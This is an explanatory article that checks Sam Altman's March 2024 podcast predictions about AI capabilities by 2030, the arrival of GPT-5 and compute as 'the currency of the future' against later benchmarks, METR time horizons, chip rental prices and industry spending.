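# How Sam Altman's March 2024 AI predictions to Lex Fridman have held up

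## What did Altman predict for the end of the decade, and has it happened?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of AI models. On 18 March 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman released a two-hour conversation with him as episode #419 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. It was Altman's second appearance on the show. Four months earlier, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board had dismissed him, then taken him back within days. The two men discussed those events for about the first twenty minutes, then turned to AI and where it was going.

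A model is a trained AI system such as GPT-4. Compute is the processing power for training and running models, along with the chips, data centres and electricity that supply it. An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can, though definitions differ a good deal.

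In March 2024 the strongest models were OpenAI's year-old GPT-4, its updated version GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude 3 Opus, which the rival company Anthropic released on 4 March.

### The answer, and the clip of the answer

Altman expected that by the end of the decade, "and possibly somewhat sooner than that", there would be "quite capable systems that we look at and say, 'Wow, that's really remarkable.'" According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said this about an hour and a half in, after Fridman asked when humanity would build AGI. Altman said he used to love speculating about this but had come to think the question "very poorly formed", because people mean such different things by AGI. He thought it made more sense to ask when systems would be able to do "capability X or Y or Z", but he gave the prediction so as not to dodge the question.

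He added, "If we could look at it now. Maybe we've adjusted by the time we ..."

Altman predicted that a person in 2024 would be amazed if shown the AI systems of 2030, though the people of 2030 may not be. He had made much the same point earlier about his own product. He recalled that people once called GPT-3 a marvel, but it now looked "unimaginably horrible", and he thought GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with what would follow. The highlights that open the episode include the forecast but cut it off at "remarkable", so anyone who hears only that clip will think he predicted that people at the end of the decade will be amazed by their AI.

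The first qualification makes the forecast easier to score, because it specifies that the AI should be judged by the expectations people had in March 2024. But Altman also allowed that people in 2030 might be unimpressed by their AI, which makes the forecast harder to prove wrong.

### How much he risked

Altman did not give resolution criteria, the conditions that careful forecasters state in advance to decide whether a forecast came true. Although he had just recommended talking about specific capabilities, he named none. He also did not define "quite capable," and "the end of this decade" could mean December 2029 or December 2030.

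Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published timestamped notes on the whole interview the following week. He commented on this passage, "Well, yes, of course, that seems like a given?"

Specialists' expectations at the time mostly support Altman's prediction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, released in January 2024, reports a late-2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch on its own, and at least even odds that one would write a song listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new release. They gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. These forecasts are now dated and are useful here only as a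 record of opinion when Altman spoke. But each included a task, a date and a probability, so each could turn out badly wrong. Altman's prediction of "quite capable systems" by 2030 was modest compared with what these researchers already expected by 2028.

Still, calling the forecast "a given" goes slightly too far, because it ruled out a plateau near GPT-4's level, which was a plausible outcome in March 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The March 2023 release of GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the index, and Claude 3 Opus, the leader at the time of the interview, scores 126.5. The best score had barely moved in a year, and the error margins on both figures are many times larger than the gap between them.

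The best score then rose 36 points in a little over two years, reaching 162.5 with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. By comparison, GPT-4 was 13 points ahead of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same index. Epoch attributes the change of pace largely to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first of them in September 2024, and since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training. In an earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI's best estimate of when the pace changed was 8 April 2024, three weeks after the episode came out. The closeness of the dates means little, because the 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

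The speed-up probably doesn't make Altman's forecast look bolder in hindsight. If reasoning models had never arrived and progress had continued along Epoch's slower trend of about 6.4 points a year, the index would, by rough extrapolation, have reached Fable 5's level in the spring of 2029, still within the decade. Altman's forecast only needed the existing trend to continue, and the breakthrough moved the date forward by about three years.

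### From five minutes to a working week

The interview contains a better baseline than an index score, which is a poor guide to whether an onlooker from 2024 would be impressed. Altman told Fridman that GPT-4 gave "a very small glimpse" of longer work, in which the model breaks a job into steps, searches the internet, writes code and puts the results together. He said, "When that works, which is not very often, it's very magical." Asked what he meant, he talked about a model doing a "10 step problem on its own", which he said GPT-4 managed only "sometimes".

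A few minutes earlier he had proposed measuring this by the tasks AI can do rather than the jobs it will take. He suggested asking how many of the economy's five-second tasks it can do, then how many of the five-minute tasks, the five-hour tasks and "maybe even the five-day tasks".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure very like that one a year later. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks, six times per task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. In its simplest form the curve is

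p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human's time, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h the chance is one half. So a two-hour horizon means that the agent would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the agent runs for two hours; on tasks it can do, it is usually several times faster than the human.

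The table lists these horizons alongside Epoch's index. The horizons up to November 2025 come from Epoch's copy of METR's data, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last row is based on *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's account of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

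| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 126 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6 minutes | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 30 minutes | 134 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 155 |
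| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | no score in the September 2026 data |

On Altman's own scale of task lengths, the best models could handle five-minute tasks when he spoke and have since reached five-day tasks, at least for software. If five days means a forty-hour working week, the task length has doubled eight or nine times in 32 months. Faisal gives METR's current doubling time as 3.6 months.

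It is fair to question how far to trust the longest times in that table. METR's older set of tasks had too few long ones, and METR warned that it could not use the set to measure anything above 16 hours reliably. The November update added tasks that take people far longer. For shorter tasks, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the early progress after GPT-4 was easy in this way. But the rise from half an hour to a working week, which was eightyfold in about two years, lies entirely outside the range where Fithian found this effect.

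*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The latest horizon of forty hours might therefore really be seventeen hours or ninety, but either would be a large increase from five minutes.

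None of this shows directly that a person from March 2024 would say "wow", and the nearest evidence is how informed people have had to revise their expectations. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By 5 March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she had written that her software forecasts felt "much too conservative". The working-week figure from November is around the top of her range. If someone who follows these measurements closely could be surprised after making a forecast in 2026, Fridman's 2024 audience would probably be surprised by the same result.

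### What happened to programming

Fridman also asked how much programming people would be doing in five or ten years. "A lot," Altman answered, but "in a very different shape". He said some people might program entirely in natural language, while the best programmers would use a mix of tools, including a language like C when they needed it.

Jarred Sumner's July 2026 account, "Rewriting Bun in Rust", describes a case of this. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software. Sumner ported it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the port took 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines of old code a day. No one could type and check code that fast. The engineer's job had become to direct and inspect the work, which fits Altman's phrase well.

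A port also suits AI agents well, because the old program already defines what the new one has to do. Engineers can compare the two, and agents can find many of their own mistakes. An agent has much less to check its work against when it has to decide what a program should do. So the Bun port is good evidence that the shape of programming has changed, but weaker evidence about how much of programming as a whole AI can take over.

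### Where the models still disappoint

The same split appears beyond programming. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

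METR tested models on some of that work for its November update. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and called it a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development (METR, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch's Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

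These results would be strong evidence against a prediction of AGI, but they are weak evidence against Altman's prediction of "quite capable systems", since a system can fall short of a good employee and still be far more capable than anything available in 2024. They are better evidence for his second qualification, because people have adjusted in less than three years. In March 2024 Altman was pleased when a model sometimes completed ten steps alone. By late 2026 evaluators were asking whether a model could do a research job, and marking it down when it could not.

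### The stronger version of 2025

In September 2025, Altman made a bolder prediction, telling the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were not "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). The article's headline goes further than the quotation, because doing some things that people cannot do is far from surpassing human intelligence in general. In the same interview, Altman allowed that AI might still fail at things people find easy.

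Even so, the restatement usefully replaces onlookers' amazement, which fades as people get used to the technology, with a comparison to human ability. "Very surprised" also expresses more confidence than the "I expect" Altman used in 2024. But he did not say who "we ourselves" are. If the phrase means an ordinary person working alone, software met the condition long before 2025. If it means humanity's best experts with years to spend, the condition is very hard to meet, and the AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems in November 2026 are the strongest candidates for meeting it. A critic and an admirer could therefore score the same result differently.

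The 2024 wording is easier to judge. It has come true with at least three years to spare, by the standard Altman asked for, which was how things would look to someone in March 2024. He set no threshold, so the prediction can't be given an exact date, but in February 2026 Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour software tasks about half the time, which is well beyond a model that sometimes managed ten steps. Altman deserves some credit for ruling out a plateau after a year in which the best scores had not improved, but little for foresight beyond that, because his prediction would also have come true if progress had been much slower.

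## When did GPT-5 arrive, and was it the leap he expected?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly 17 months after the interview. Altman had declined to give Fridman a date, but he promised "an amazing new model this year", with a name still to be chosen, and said OpenAI had "a lot of other important things to release first". He also wondered aloud about releasing GPT-5 "in a different way". Earlier in the interview, he had said that "the delta between 5 and 4" would equal the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.

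### The date

When Fridman asked when GPT-5 was coming out, Altman said, "I don't know. That's the honest answer." Within three days, Business Insider, citing two anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI planned to release it that summer. The Decoder's *GPT-5, reportedly coming this summer, is "materially better" than GPT-4* repeats this and adds that the model was still in training. CGTN's *OpenAI reportedly to launch 'materially better' GPT-5 in mid-2024* (2024) quotes a chief executive who had seen a demonstration and found it "really good", but notes that OpenAI had set no release date.

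GPT-5 did not come out that summer. Altman's answer held up better than the leak, though "I don't know" made no prediction that could have been wrong. The sources may have described a real model that was later given a different name. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that GPT-4.5, which came out the following February, was probably an attempt at GPT-5. It is unclear whether GPT-4.5 was the model those customers saw.

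The table lists OpenAI's main releases up to GPT-5, with the company's own scores on two benchmarks. It leaves out smaller models and GPT-4.1. GPQA consists of very hard science questions, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software.

| Model | Released | GPQA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 54% | 31% |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 73% | – |
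| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 71% | 38% |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 83% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 86% | 75% |

So other important things did come first. Two models could be the "amazing new model" of 2024. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation, replying in about a third of a second on average, and OpenAI gave it to free users. But OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that it only matched GPT-4 Turbo on text, reasoning and coding. The o1 model fits better. It did things no earlier OpenAI model could do, and it broke with the GPT naming scheme, which suits Altman's remark that he didn't know what the model would be called. He never said which one he meant, and either could be called amazing.

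Fortune (2025) recounts that by late 2024 several reports had described OpenAI's next big model as late and over budget. Altman published a roadmap on 12 February 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Altman wrote that GPT-4.5 would come next and would be the last model that did not reason before answering. GPT-5 would follow, combining much of OpenAI's technology, including o3, which OpenAI would not release separately. When asked for dates, Altman replied "weeks / months".

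GPT-4.5 arrived 15 days later. In early April Altman reversed the plan for o3, and OpenAI released it by itself on April 16. GPT-5 came almost six months after the roadmap, roughly consistent with his estimate of "months". Even when the model was in development and he controlled the plan, Altman could not reliably say what would ship in the next ten weeks, so his "I don't know" in 2024 was probably sincere.

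### The "new paradigm"

A few minutes before the GPT-5 question, Fridman observed that GPT-4 spends about the same compute on each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. He asked whether there was room for slower thinking. "I think there will be a new paradigm for that kind of thinking," Altman said. He wanted an AI to "think harder about a harder problem" and to answer easy questions faster. He said that proving Fermat's Last Theorem should take more compute than giving today's date.

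Altman was vague about the method. Asked whether it could look like a language model talking to itself, he said, "Maybe." Fridman then brought up Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project, which Altman would not discuss. He said better reasoning was an important direction, but added, "We haven't cracked the code yet."

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, less than six months later. If every token takes about the same amount of compute, a model can use more compute on a question only by producing more tokens, which is what o1 does. Before it replies, it in effect talks to itself, writing out a long chain of thought that users see only in summary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning taught the model to use this chain of thought to split hard steps into simpler ones, notice its mistakes, and try another approach when one fails.

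The gains were large on problems with clearly right or wrong answers. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in America, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. With more compute, o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when it used a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts. This was Altman's idea of allocating more compute to harder problems. On some writing tasks, however, human testers did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

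Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief at the time, also used Altman's word. "This is what we consider the new paradigm," she told Wired, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI debuts the "o1" series, pushing the boundaries of AI reasoning* (2024). The shared wording proves little, since both worked at the company building the model. A model ready for the public in September was probably well advanced in March, so Altman was partly describing work he could already see. That makes his remark "We haven't cracked the code" look either modest or guarded. Still, what he said about this paradigm was the most useful thing he told Fridman about the next two years. A listener who took it seriously would have been better prepared for what followed than one who expected a larger GPT-4.

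GPT-5 brought the other half of what Altman wanted, quick answers to easy questions. In ChatGPT, it combines a fast model with a slower reasoning model, and a router chooses between them based on how hard the request looks, what tools it needs and whether the user has asked for careful thought.

### Measuring the two steps

Altman didn't say how he would measure his "delta". He had just described how GPT-3 went from amazing to embarrassing once GPT-4 existed, so he presumably meant how much more capable the new model would seem.

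After GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Hardly any test works for all three models. Before GPT-5 arrived, models were already scoring near the maximum on most benchmarks where GPT-3 had scored above a trivial level. o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Epoch therefore used different benchmarks for each step, choosing ones that were widely cited at the time and hard for the older model, and counted the percentage points gained. Both steps showed dramatic improvement. For a sense of scale, GPT-4o scored 12% on the 2024 AIME, and GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 exam.

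This method can show that neither step was small but not that the two were equal, because Epoch chose tests that the older model failed, which left room for a big gain both times. Epoch acknowledges that its selection was subjective and that raw percentage points are a crude measure, since going from 90% to 95% may be harder than going from 50% to 55%. Epoch also had no scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests and used later versions instead, so its comparison probably understates GPT-5's gain.

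METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, put GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale. According to Epoch, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. That is 5.2 doublings in about 33 months, then 4.6 in about 29, so the pace was nearly the same, at a little over six months per doubling.

That looks like a good result for Altman, but the second step covered an easier range. Much of GPT-5's 25-fold gain was in task lengths below half an hour, where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly harder for an AI. GPT-5 therefore seems to have been a leap of the same order as GPT-4, though probably somewhat smaller.

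### Why so many people were disappointed

It did not feel that way in August 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The forecaster Peter Wildeford was milder in *GPT-5*, but reported that the testers he trusted were unimpressed and that the emerging consensus was "an incremental improvement". The mathematician Daniel Litt, for example, saw no noticeable gain in mathematical work. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that the model was "not a big step up from GPT-4"; its writer had expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

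Most of these people had been using o3 for four months, so their baseline for GPT-5 was o3 rather than GPT-4. When o3 came out, OpenAI (2025) called it and the smaller model released with it "a step change in ChatGPT's capabilities". On both benchmarks in the table above, o3 accounted for about nine-tenths of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. People who had followed each release therefore saw only the last part of that improvement when GPT-5 arrived.

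*Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article in Puck, describes this run of releases as a slowdown from giant leaps to incremental gains. Each release did bring a smaller gain, but the releases also came much closer together, and by Epoch's index the best models improved faster after o1 than before it. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* notes that GPT-3.5 was useful for little more than a proof of concept, while companies such as Duolingo and Stripe could build GPT-4 into their products. Later gains of the same size may feel smaller because models are already useful enough to build into products.

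Altman told Fridman that "AI and surprise don't go together" and that progress felt continuous from inside OpenAI. If outsiders still saw leaps, he said, perhaps the company should release its work in smaller pieces. That is the plainest meaning of releasing GPT-5 "in a different way", and OpenAI largely did release its work in smaller pieces.

At launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without warning. The router then failed, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, and the company gave paying users their old models back. Few people probably asked for GPT-3 back when GPT-4 came out in 2023. About a week after GPT-5's launch, Altman admitted to reporters that OpenAI had botched parts of the rollout, and in October he told Wired that the mood had been bad at launch but had since improved.

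The small-steps explanation is a better defense of Altman's 2024 prediction than of OpenAI's 2025 marketing. Altman had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", which include o3. GPT-5's measured gains over o3 were uneven. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a gain of only 2.4 points on GPQA and a slightly lower score than o3's on a simulated airline help desk. On a similar test set at a phone company, however, the score rose from 58% to 97%, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it rose from 16% to 26%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5 made about six times fewer factual errors than o3 on open-ended questions.

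Many people on ChatGPT's free tier, however, went straight from GPT-4o to a system that could reason, which is presumably why Wildeford's subtitle is "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people".

### The leap in computing power that did not happen

Each earlier GPT generation had used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, another such step would have taken about 10^27 arithmetic operations. GPT-5 broke this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely trained it on less compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain.

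The reason is a change in training that began with o1. Developers pre-train a model on a huge amount of text, then post-train it to behave usefully and, since o1, to reason. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Epoch estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and data than it could spare while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

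The estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It also expected the drop in final-run compute to be brief, with GPT-6 probably needing more training compute than GPT-4.5 did.

Anyone who took Altman's "delta" to mean another hundredfold increase in scale was wrong about GPT-5, and *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* argues that many people judged the model as though it had been scaled up that much. But Altman hadn't said it would be, and when Fridman asked whether the obstacle to GPT-5 was computing power or technique, Altman answered, "It's always all of these."

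A better complaint is that OpenAI decides which model gets the name. GPT-4.5 was its largest model yet, and if it began as GPT-5, the prediction came close to failing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in only 57% to 63% of comparisons, and that it scored far below the much smaller o3-mini on mathematics. It would have been a disappointment as GPT-5, but OpenAI called it GPT-4.5 and saved the name for a better model. A company that can wait until a model is good enough for the name has a good chance of being right about how good that model will be, as long as rivals don't force it to release sooner.

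### GPT-5 after GPT-6

OpenAI now describes GPT-5 in the past tense and directs visitors to GPT-6. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. By METR's figures, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is roughly 17 times GPT-5's. The ratio is approximate because METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements. Taken at face value, it makes the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 nearly as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in less than half the time.

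## Has computing power become "the currency of the future"?

Altman told Fridman, "I think compute is going to be the currency of the future." He added that it would be "maybe the most precious commodity in the world" and that people should invest heavily to make much more of it. Fridman had just said that Altman "tweeted about needing $7 trillion", which Altman denied: "I never said, like, 'We're raising $7 trillion.'" When Fridman brought up his joke about making it eight, Altman said he makes such jokes once misinformation is already out in the world. Fridman suggested that the misinformation might still have some insight behind it, and Altman responded with his prediction about compute.

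### Where the $7 trillion came from

The figure comes from a February 2024 Wall Street Journal story. Its opening, reproduced by OODA Loop (2024), reports that Altman was in talks with investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about expanding the world's chip-making capacity. An unnamed person told the Journal that the project "could require raising as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion". Maginative's *Sam Altman Is Raising Trillions to Boost the World’s Chip-Building Capacity* adds that the money would pay for perhaps dozens of new chip factories, which existing chipmakers would build and run.

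Retellings such as Maginative's turned one source's estimate of what a project might need into the sum Altman was raising, and by the time of the interview Fridman remembered it as a tweet. Fortune (2024) calculated that the sum was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023, and quoted the investor Sam Lessin, who called the plan "showmanship".

Altman denied only that he had named the sum. He did not tell Fridman whether the talks had taken place, and he immediately argued for the kind of investment the Journal had described.

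### The argument about demand

Altman began with phones, saying that perhaps 6 billion people own one and that if they replace it every two years, the world needs about 3 billion phone chips a year. Making 30 billion chips would not sell ten times as many phones, because most people want only one.

Altman thought compute would behave more like energy, where the amount people use depends on the price. If compute were very cheap, he would have an AI read his email all day, suggest what to work on, and try to cure cancer. If it were very expensive, he might use it only for cancer research.

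Economists call the strength of this response the price elasticity of demand. A simple model of it is

Q = A × P^(−e)

where Q is the amount of compute people buy, P is its price, e is the elasticity, and A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how useful the AI is. Total spending is P × Q. The table shows what happens when the price falls tenfold and A stays the same. The elasticities are illustrative, not estimates.

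| Elasticity (e) | Use of compute | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | falls to a tenth |
| 0.5 | rises 3.2 times | falls to about a third |
| 1 | rises 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | rises 32 times | rises 3.2 times |

Altman's phone chip example is close to the first row. His email example shows only that e is above zero for compute, but anyone who borrows money to build data centres needs a stronger claim to be true. If e is 0.5, cheap compute would increase use, as Altman predicted, but would still cut the industry's income by two-thirds.

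### What has happened to prices

The price of using a model has dropped steeply. OpenAI charged developers $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at its launch in 2023, and $1.25 for GPT-5 in 2025. Use has risen sharply. Google said at its developer conference in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier.

These figures aren't enough to conclude that e is well above 1. Models improved a great deal over the same period, reasoning models write far more tokens per question, and Google added AI answers to its search results without users asking for them. In the model above, A rose while P fell, and the totals don't separate their effects.

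Rents for the chips themselves, by contrast, have risen. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, two generations behind the newest. Its hourly rent reached $3.28 on 7 September 2026, up 22% in a month, according to figures from the compute-trading platform Ornn reported in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were apparently renting the old ones instead. Ten days later, the cloud company Nebius announced its own price increases, which 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* lists.

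| Nvidia chip | Ornn, 7 September 2026 | Nebius, before 1 October | Nebius, from 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $3.85 | $4.50 |
| H200 | $4.56 | $4.50 | $5.40 |
| B200 | $6.75 | $7.15 | $8.50 |
| B300 | – | $7.85 | $9.50 |

The industry was adding data centres at a record pace, which would have pushed chip rents down if demand had stayed fixed. Rents rose instead, so demand was growing faster than supply, at least in those months. This is good evidence for Altman's broad claim that the world would want "a tremendous amount of compute", but it doesn't support his mechanism, in which low prices create the demand, because prices were rising.

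The size of the rise is uncertain. The H100's hourly rent had ranged from the mid-$2 range to over $3 within 30 days. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertised rates. The newer chips seem to have stayed expensive. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 by 28 November, though this was an implied price and not a record of deals.

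### Is it money?

Economists usually define money by what it does. People pay with it, they state prices in it, and they save it.

Compute performs none of the functions of money well. Companies buy it with dollars, and although they describe the size of a data centre in gigawatts of electrical power, they write the contract in dollars. Compute is worst as a store of value, because an hour that a chip spends idle can't be saved for later. The chip itself lasts longer, and in 2026 the rental value of a four-year-old H100 was briefly rising, but that makes it a productive asset, like a lorry during a lorry shortage. Its owner still expects it to wear out or become obsolete.

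Altman came closest to describing a literal currency in May 2024, when he wondered on the All-In podcast whether the future might hold "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would receive a share of the compute behind some future model, GPT-7 in his example, and could use it, resell it or donate it to medical research. Like money, these shares could be traded, but most people would presumably sell theirs for dollars to buy anything else, so they would work more like a dividend paid in goods. An allowance of AI usage that an employer adds to salaries is similar, because an engineer may value it highly but can't pay rent with it.

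Financial exchanges have taken up Altman's phrase. In August 2026, CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures markets, announced futures contracts on the rental price of H100 and B200 chips. Its head of energy products, Pete Keavey, called compute the currency of the AI era, according to the Chinese text of the announcement in 金融界's *芝商所(CME.US)计划于10月5日推出算力期货 开辟对冲AI风险新途径* (2026). He also compared compute with oil and said the contracts would make it a standardised, tradable commodity. The comparison with oil fits better, because a futures contract lets a buyer fix a price now for something needed later, and a company that wants to fix the dollar price of compute is treating it as a cost.

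The market is not very standardised yet either. Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data supplies the price indexes for the contracts, said in the same announcement that two firms could pay different prices for the same amount of computing power without either knowing which price was fairer. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, expected the contracts to give compute its first public reference price. The contracts missed their planned 5 October launch. *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME would not have approval in time from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that by late October the regulator had received more than 100 responses to a request for views. *Compute Desk raises $45m to build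 clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) noted that on 18 November two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were still seeking permission to list compute futures.

Compute is not a currency, but that should count only slightly against Altman. He called it a "commodity" in the next sentence and spent the rest of his answer on how a commodity's price affects its use.

### The most precious commodity?

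Measured by spending, compute has moved a long way towards Altman's description. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's 2026 article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Those plans total as much as $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025.

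Those four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Even so, $7 trillion for the whole industry no longer looks implausible.

Calling computing power the "most precious" commodity is still a stretch. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels of oil a day, which costs about $2.6 trillion a year at $70 a barrel. That is over three times what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. But Altman was talking about the future and set no date, so this comparison doesn't prove him wrong.

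OpenAI's spending plans have gone down and then up. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The following February the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. By July that projection had reportedly risen to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation from the same month, obtained by the Financial Times, that put the figure at $856 billion. Stan cautions that this figure covers "computing power and infrastructure" and the February figure only compute, so some of the increase may come from a change of definition.

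### The case that this is too much

The July presentation projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from roughly $36 billion in 2026. To reach that, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about 77% a year for four years. Between 2026 and 2030, the company expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in, and Stan points out that this figure excludes what its partners are financing on its behalf.

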